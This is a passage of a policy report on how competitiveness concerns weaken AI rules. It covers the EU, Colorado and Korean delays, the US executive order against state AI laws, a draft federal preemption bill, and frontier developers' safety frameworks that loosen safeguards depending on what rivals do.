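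The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, used its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* to announce a grace period of at least a year for fines. It is also holding off on investigations except in exceptional cases, and describes its approach as "minimum regulation", according to the US government's International Trade Administration. IAPP's critical article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that described the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

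The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 (Park, 2026), which would not worry a large developer even without the grace period. Holding off on investigations probably matters more, because the ministry learns less about how developers test their models and has less evidence to use once the grace period ends.

The ministry had a reasonable case for going slowly. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the government had not prepared enough in the 13 months before the Act took effect. It would be unfair to fine companies under rules that officials had barely explained. The Korean method also has an advantage over a later start date, because companies already have a legal duty to comply and the ministry can still step in if something goes badly wrong.

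### What became of the postponed duties

| Law | What lawmakers or officials put off | Had enforcement begun? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties, by 12 to 16 months | No, the duties had not started | Main requirements kept, some related duties diluted, application due from December 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | The whole law, by five months | No, the law never started | Repealed, with a weaker law due in January 2027 |
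| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Fines and most investigations, by at least a year | The duties apply, but officials planned to act only in exceptional cases | Fines deferred until at least January 2027 |

One postponed duty took effect on 2 December 2026, and generative AI systems that were on sale in the EU before August must now mark their output as artificial. The delay lasted four months, which gave opponents little time to seek another.

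The longer a duty is delayed, the more exposed it is to being weakened or dropped, because companies can already estimate what they will spend on complying, but nobody can yet point to a person the duty has protected. Delay is also unfair to companies that prepared on time. They have paid for staff and audits that slower rivals have so far avoided, and they may be less willing to prepare for the next date. The EU's high-risk duties face at least one more review before they start. The omnibus was the first step of the Commission's simplification plan, and the second is a "fitness check" of the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws.

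## Minimal burden as a ground for attacking state AI laws

The EU, Colorado and South Korea each eased one of their own AI laws. The US federal government has instead used a competitiveness qualifier against state AI laws. The qualifier is a statement of purpose, which is normally the hardest type to invoke. President Trump tried to give it force by ordering federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws and withhold money from them.

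### From a policy to a charge against the states

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. It required agencies to undo measures taken under President Biden's 2023 AI order that hindered that policy. Those measures were all federal, so the order did not affect state laws.

Trump used the policy against state AI laws in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. Section 2 of the order, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), commits the country to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". According to section 1, state laws make up a patchwork of 50 regimes that is hardest on start-ups, some force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and some regulate business beyond the state's borders.

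The old chemicals law called for the "least burdensome" requirements but also required adequate protection. Section 2 of the order uses the similar phrase "minimally burdensome" but sets no level of protection, so a law that prevents a disaster at modest cost can conflict with the policy as easily as a useless one. The order also calls for a list of "onerous" laws without defining the word. The commerce secretary decides which laws are onerous after consulting White House advisers, and states have no right to a hearing.

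### The order's instructions

WLF (2026), a legal foundation that favours free markets, reported in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) attributed some of the delay to the difficulty of devising new policies that would survive in court.

| Section | Instruction | Due | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Justice Department must set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws | 10 January | Set up on 9 January |
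| 4 | The Commerce Department must publish a list of onerous state laws | 11 March | Unpublished in late June, and no sign of it since |
| 5 | Commerce must bar listed states from some broadband money | 11 March | No known decision |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when consumer law overrides state rules on AI output | 11 March | Draft released for comment in July |
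| 8 | White House advisers must propose a law to override state AI laws | No date | Four-page framework released in March |

Commerce's list must include any state law that requires models to alter "truthful outputs" or unconstitutionally requires developers to disclose information. The disclosure criterion could cover frontier safety laws, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Until Commerce publishes the list, legislators cannot be sure whether a bill would put their state on it.

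Under the second part of Section 5, agencies must consider whether they can withhold other grants from a state with a conflicting law unless it signs a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. The law would stay on the books, but developers would know that nobody could fine them under it. No state is known to have signed such an agreement.

Section 8 exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI. This exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress, and the task force may still challenge a law on any of these subjects.

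### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Federal law includes the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under those statutes. An executive order directs federal officials, and a president cannot use one to cancel a state law without authority from Congress. Simon, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden pointed out in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation* that the December order does not suspend any state law or give companies a defence against state enforcement. They advised businesses to keep complying with state laws.

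The policy can therefore guide the task force's choice of targets, but in court the task force needs some other argument.

A challenger could argue that a state AI law interferes with interstate commerce. Courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states, or whose burden on trade between states clearly exceeds its local benefits. The second rule is a kind of burden test, but the challenger has to prove the burden and the judge has to consider the benefits. Challenges under this rule are also hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A Texas developer would have a similar problem if it objected to the cost of a test required by California.

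The task force can also argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, but Congress has passed no general AI safety statute that could create such a conflict. In its draft policy statement, the FTC tries to fill part of that gap with the long-standing federal ban on deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that secretly distort their models' answers to serve an ideological agenda. The FTC cited Colorado's original law as an example and said such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that the draft would violate free speech by making officials judge which answers are accurate. The draft is weak support for a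 lawsuit because a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and judges can read it differently.

Free speech challenges are probably the more serious threat to safety laws. A developer can argue that a duty to publish its risk assessments forces it to speak. Courts accept duties to disclose plain facts about a product more readily than duties to express an opinion, and they could treat a statement that a model's remaining risk is acceptable as either fact or opinion.

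### The cases against Colorado and Minnesota

The Justice Department has backed two lawsuits against state AI laws, both filed by Elon Musk's company xAI. It does not appear to have filed one on its own, which WLF expected to be harder.

The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's original anti-discrimination law on 24 April 2026, about two weeks after xAI filed it. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) explains that the department argued the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing developers to treat people differently by race or sex. The department did not rely on either of the two grounds that the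 order names, interstate commerce and conflict with a federal rule.

The court order that blocked Colorado's law is poor evidence that the law was unconstitutional, because the state's attorney general had agreed to pause enforcement three days earlier, on the day the department joined the case. WLF still counts the order as the task force's first win.

Minnesota chose to defend its ban on AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic sexual images. xAI sued over the ban in July on free speech grounds. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law, though according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* it took no side on whether the judge should suspend the ban. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* reports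 that the department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the industry.

In September the judge refused for the second time to block the ban, finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). xAI did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in curbing such images. Developers would find it harder to limit themselves to that concession in a dispute over frontier safety, because the state would be trying to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.

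The Minnesota filing also appears to conflict with the White House's assurance that it would not target laws protecting consumers and children. The Associated Press reported that assurance in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The broadband money

The federal broadband programme has about $42 billion to connect homes and businesses, and roughly half of it is left over after the states' main construction plans. States hoped to spend the rest on other projects, such as better emergency call systems. Section 5 of the order would deny this money to any state with a listed law.

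Commerce may not have the power to do that. Courts generally expect Congress to state a grant's conditions clearly and tie them to the grant's purpose, and Simon and colleagues expected a constitutional challenge on this point. Doris Matsui, a Democratic congresswoman from California, told a hearing in June that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The order directs Commerce to describe how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects, presumably to tie the condition to the grant's purpose. That connection is weak because requiring tests of an AI model does not make laying cable more expensive.

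At the same hearing Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, said there was "no final decision" on linking the money to AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September her agency set aside some of the remaining $21 billion for homes that the first round had missed. An outside estimate in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) put the cost at $5.6–9.3 billion, which would leave about $12–15 billion subject to the order's threat. The agency put off guidance on other uses until it knew the cost, a process that could take up to 277 days. Senators from both parties were still pressing for that guidance at the end of September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

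So far the delay has affected states whether or not they regulate AI, so it gives legislatures little reason to drop an AI bill. A state may also take the money and contest the terms. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the state accepted $1.4 billion from the programme while standing by its net neutrality laws, which require internet providers to treat all traffic alike and which the programme forbids. California could try the same approach if Commerce ever adds a condition about AI.

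### Laws passed and bills softened

States had enacted 109 AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. Part of that fall may be because four states, including Texas, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

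If the threat to broadband money were working, states with more to lose should have passed fewer laws. States without a new AI law did have more broadband funding on average, at $921 million each compared with $742 million for states with one, but California accounts for the whole difference. Babwah Brennen expected California to pass AI laws later in the year, which would reverse the pattern, with averages of $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for states with one. California has since enacted several. Party also made little difference, as 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

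Bills that legislators withdrew or softened because of the order are much harder to count, and nobody seems to have published a tally. Axios reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed. Babwah Brennen found that new laws had shifted towards child safety and data centres, two of the subjects the order spares, but thought both would have drawn attention anyway. Connecticut adopted whistleblower protections for frontier developers' employees and left out risk assessments and audits. State politicians can also reach such compromises on their own. Before the order, governors had vetoed or derailed broader AI bills they considered too hard on industry.

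Illinois, by contrast, passed a law requiring outside audits of large frontier developers, with a nearly unanimous vote. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state is "pretty independent". The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over this law or the frontier safety laws in California and New York, although these laws govern the companies most important to "AI dominance".

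### The three-year freeze

Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower version in a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI and how companies deploy it. Trahan says the draft would displace a California law that makes developers summarise their training data. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", so that federal law would impose similar duties and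 state attorneys general could enforce them. Developers who broke the federal safety requirements could pay up to $1 million a day.

Much would depend on the distinction between development and deployment. A duty to test a model for bioweapon assistance before release could count as either, and a developer facing a state fine would argue that testing is part of development. According to WLF, Anthropic wanted the freeze "construed narrowly", with any doubt resolved in the states' favour.

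The draft also contains a burden test unrelated to state laws. Licensed auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If its expected benefits were only $80 billion, it would fail. Developers would therefore have a reason to give auditors generous forecasts of their models' benefits.

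Safety groups mostly criticized the freeze. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed overriding the states. WLF reports that the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

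### One national rule or none

Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty sets of rules. Jones (2026), writing for a technology trade association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, points to definitions, duties and enforcement standards that vary from state to state. If working out each state's law costs $50,000 in legal fees, a company selling in thirty states pays $1.5 million. A large developer would barely notice that expense, but it could stop a start-up from selling nationally. The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws because their main duties fall on the largest developers.

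State laws can impose different duties without conflicting. If one state requires an incident report within three days and another within ten, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three. The laws do conflict if one state requires a chatbot company to check users' identity documents and another forbids the company to collect them.

There are better reasons for a national rule on the most dangerous models. A federal agency can use classified weapons information that no state has, and voters in other states have no say over a California law that shapes the models they use. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). State officials evidently don't object to federal rules as such.

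These are reasons to add a federal duty, but the December order adds none. If the task force defeated every state frontier law, developers would be left mainly with the voluntary federal reviews of new models that Trump set up in June. Babwah Brennen notes that the administration has also restricted or delayed some releases on national security grounds. That may well have prevented harm, but officials decide case by case, so a developer cannot tell in advance what it must do to be safe enough. The June draft would at least put binding duties in place of the frontier laws it displaced. Its weakness is that for three years states could not respond to a new danger in how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing.

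## Company safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

The state frontier safety laws largely leave developers to write their own frameworks, so a developer can add a competitiveness qualifier without a legislature's approval. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, counted 13 organisations with a framework in October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to how their models' risks compared with those of rivals' models.

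Anthropic and OpenAI set a threshold for a dangerous capability, then allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison with others part of the threshold itself, so a model may not count as dangerous if people can already get similar help elsewhere. Outsiders are less likely to notice this second kind of comparison, because the company never has to announce that it has relaxed its safeguards.

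### Anthropic's exceptions from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. An ordinary competitor with weak misuse filters would not have met this description.

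Anthropic greatly widened the exception in October 2024. It wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. The exception no longer required a bad actor, an emergency or a conversation with a government. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this "escape clause" was in a footnote, where it stayed until February 2026.

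METR suggested exceptions of this kind when it first proposed the frameworks, in case cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. Its advice, which Karnofsky (2026) reproduces in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote. A developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was "no longer safe". Under the footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards before making the case for regulation.

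The 2024 clause also covered a rival that was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast about a model nobody outside the rival company had tested. Anthropic had trouble judging even its own models. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection. It applied the stronger safeguards anyway. Anthropic would have far less evidence about a rival's unfinished model, and a wrong guess could lead to weaker safeguards.

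### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic hopes to promote the recommendations but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version drops the promise to pause, which had always been conditional because of a footnote. But Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many people took that description at face value.

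The rules on weapons show what changed. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and security for the model's weights. For models that could help more capable teams develop novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, which would protect the weights from theft by state-level attackers. Under the old policy, this was Anthropic's own next security standard. Anthropic now promises only to extend its existing protections to the new threats, identify the most worrying ones and advise policymakers about them.

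Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The larger change, as Williams and Freund observe, is where future ones start. Anthropic used to start from a high level that it could lower if its rivals were careless, and it now starts from a lower level that it raises if they are careful or if it has a clear lead.

This reversal matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. Suppose it has a model that requires stronger security but cannot tell how well a competitor protects a similar one. In 2025 the stronger standard would still have applied, because Anthropic needed a reason to depart from it. Under the new policy, the weaker standard would apply unless that uncertainty were resolved. Developers keep much of their security work secret, so Anthropic will probably be unsure most of the time.

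### Three scenarios in the current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since rewriting it.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
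| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it significantly reduces risk and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

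A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady pace of progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. A model that could help build a biological weapon but could not automate research would therefore not require a delay under either of the first two scenarios.

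The two scenarios also leave a gap. Suppose five developers are about to have highly capable models, and four of them can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic is not in the lead, so the first scenario doesn't apply, and the fifth developer is careless, so the second doesn't either. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, although this is the situation in which another poorly protected model would be most worrying. It would still have to carry out its own plans, and it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. In April it had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that is much weaker than a duty because any company already has that freedom.

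Anthropic says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, expected these commitments to do little good or harm and saw them mainly as a way to signal the company's intentions.

The disclosure rules are more demanding than those of 2024. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some of those it uses only internally. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its marginal risk is low, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

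Normally the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve it too. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. These checks give people other than the chief executive a chance to object, which the footnote did not. But Anthropic still writes the report, decides whether the absolute risk is high, and can redact the public version.

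Anthropic made these changes because it fears that a developer that pauses will fall behind while others continue with weak safeguards, and that the least careful companies will then set the pace of development. It wrote in both the February and July versions that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did not mention rivals' safeguards. The company added a section headed "Marginal risk" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, published in April 2025. It applies if another developer develops or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical capability level "without instituting comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards for that capability, but it must:

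- rigorously confirm that this has happened
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- share information to support that claim

As written, OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of those that let a company lower its safeguards. A rival's weak biology filter would not justify relaxing OpenAI's protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also make a public acknowledgement, which critics and customers can respond to.

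However, OpenAI itself decides whether all the conditions are met. It does not say what counts as rigorous confirmation or who should receive the supporting information. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also loosens whenever the rival's standard falls. If the rival had no misuse filter, even a poor filter would satisfy this requirement. Much then depends on OpenAI's judgement that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, which is hard to get right.

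OpenAI's clause covers models that a rival has developed but not released, which outsiders usually cannot test. The company's shorter public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the month it appeared.

OpenAI has since published a separate document on how it complies with the law. When it announced the document in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). But that August the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the April 2025 wording may not last.

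### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not refer to rivals. The company added a broad clause in February 2025 and later narrowed it. The 2025 clause said that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", which could have applied to any safeguard in the framework. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not require itself to confirm anything, announce a change or stay above a rival's level.

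Google DeepMind removed it from the third version, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September. The company kept a statement that some safeguards do much less good for society unless the whole industry adopts them. It also kept a more specific exception for security, which allows the company to adjust its recommended security level if a model is not "meaningfully different" in capability from public models with weaker security. This makes some sense, since a thief gains little by stealing weights when an equivalent model is easier to get. Google DeepMind updated its announcement in April 2026, so the September wording may have changed.

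Under Meta's threshold, published in February 2025, a model is critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival has already released a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, an equally capable model from Meta may not be critical, because an attacker could have used the rival's. Two equally dangerous models released on the same day could both fall below the threshold, because neither would be essential. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

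In its framework from the same month, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research or existing tools. Its example is an internet search, though the wording could include other companies' models. These clauses are less striking than Meta's because Microsoft treats rivals' models as one consideration among several and Amazon only implies them.

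Comparing a model with a search engine is sensible, because a model that repeats what is in a library adds little danger. The comparison becomes a competitiveness qualifier when the baseline includes rivals' latest models and moves with each release. A developer can avoid this by fixing the baseline to a date. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons depends on whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need. Its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 does not make the threshold harder to reach.

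### The clauses compared

The wording for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon is from their frameworks as they stood in October 2025.

| Company and date of wording | Trigger | Proof required | Who decides | Disclosure | Lowest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor makes global catastrophe imminent | Not defined | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | To governments | None stated |
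| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Not defined | Anthropic | The overall risk from AI, and a case for US regulation | None stated |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Safeguards rise if Anthropic leads or its rivals are careful | "Clear" or "strong" evidence | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, plus board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Comparison with rivals, if Anthropic relies on it when absolute risk is high | Anthropic's own plans, including its existing weapons safeguards |
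| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | OpenAI | Public acknowledgement and supporting information | Above the rival's level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar public models have weaker security | Not defined | Google DeepMind | None in the clause | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threat would exist without Meta's model | Not defined | Meta | None in the clause | Whatever applies below the critical threshold |
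| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | An overall risk assessment | Microsoft | None in the clause | Whatever applies below the threshold |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | An assessment of the model's added help | Amazon | None in the clause | Whatever applies below the threshold |

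In every row of the table, the developer decides whether its own condition has been met. By contrast, the American courts that applied burden tests at least heard from both sides, and the EU used published trade and emissions figures to calculate its free carbon permits.

### Signs of whether companies use the clauses

Outsiders often would not know when a company had used one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to announce an adjustment, and Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. But if Microsoft decided that a model added little to what open-weight models already offered, it could simply report that the model had not reached the threshold. Counting announcements would therefore miss many uses of these clauses.

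Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons offers some evidence of how companies behave when a competitiveness clause is available. Anthropic's footnote was in force at the time, and the company could have waited for firmer evidence about its own model or argued that competitors were less careful. Instead it adopted filters that irritate some customers by blocking harmless requests. The exception evidently did not stop Anthropic from accepting a moderate drawback.

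In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company was also dealing with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

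On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first the company had given a model. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said the rating required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI slowed part of its work and spent heavily on monitoring despite commercial pressure. This counts against the view that companies will always look for ways to avoid their safety commitments. But the first company to reach a dangerous capability cannot use the marginal risk clause, because it has no careless rival to cite. A harder test would come if a competitor released a model as capable as Astra with weaker protection and OpenAI began to lose customers.

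### The case for Anthropic's rewrite

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for restructuring its policy was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A lengthy laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results. By the time such trials finish, developers have released more powerful models.

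Anthropic also cited a change in public policy as a reason for making its own safety promises conditional. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but it said policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth".

The remaining reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest standards. RAND calls its top security level, Level 5, "currently not possible" and says it will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining its own higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

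Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, went further and called the old policy harmful in some respects. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the expected security standard in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. Staff assessing a model therefore knew that an unwelcome finding could halt the company's main work, which put pressure on the assessment. A Risk Report doesn't automatically trigger such a halt, so its writers can more easily admit that a risk is high.

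This is a good argument against attaching an enormous penalty to an uncertain measurement that the company makes itself, and also for having someone else measure. An outside assessor who did not lose money when a model crossed a threshold would be under much less pressure, and the company could have kept the penalty.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to attempts to extract weapons advice without something very like the old policy. The work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common requirement. He is less sure that the policy helped security, because the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from more ordinary improvements. With the new policy, Anthropic tries to keep up the pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress.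 By April 2026 it had met two of them. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, and missing one doesn't delay a model.

Anthropic's official text describes a "collective action problem", in which each developer might accept stricter safeguards if the others did. But Karnofsky does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and thinks some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, promises to match careful competitors will seldom take effect, because some competitor will always be careless.

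### Honest conditions or a promise that might be broken

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to favor it on balance. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which Anthropic said would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise but use the footnote to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to describe its marginal risk as small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow.

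Williams and Freund saw the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause as modest because they already thought the company unlikely to keep it. But even an unreliable promise can have some value. If there were a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would keep its word, dropping the promise would remove that chance. Williams and Freund acknowledge that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause as much outcry as a broken promise.

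However, a promise that a company will probably break can mislead legislators. If they believe developers will stop on their own when models become too dangerous, they have less reason to pass a law. Karnofsky accepted that the rewrite would show regulators that companies were not planning to slow down alone, and he thought regulators should know this. The honest version is better for public policy if governments respond to it. Otherwise, it describes the danger accurately but gives up a promise the company might have kept.

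Some critics in the AI safety community were angrier about past assurances than about the new text. They said Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had relied on this when deciding where to work. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible. He also objected to treating every loosening of a policy as dishonourable, since companies would then be afraid to correct commitments that had turned out badly. His point has some merit for a new type of policy, but people who took the original promise literally now have less reason to trust the promises that replaced it.

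Other critics argued that a developer which keeps pace with a careless rival can no longer claim to be more cautious than that rival. They also asked why Anthropic had not kept the old policy and openly invoked the exception when it needed to. Under METR's original wording, that would have meant telling the authorities that Anthropic's work was no longer safe, a much stronger warning than a routine report. Karnofsky did not think this approach would obviously have been wrong, but he wanted Anthropic's teams to stop planning around standards he considered unachievable.

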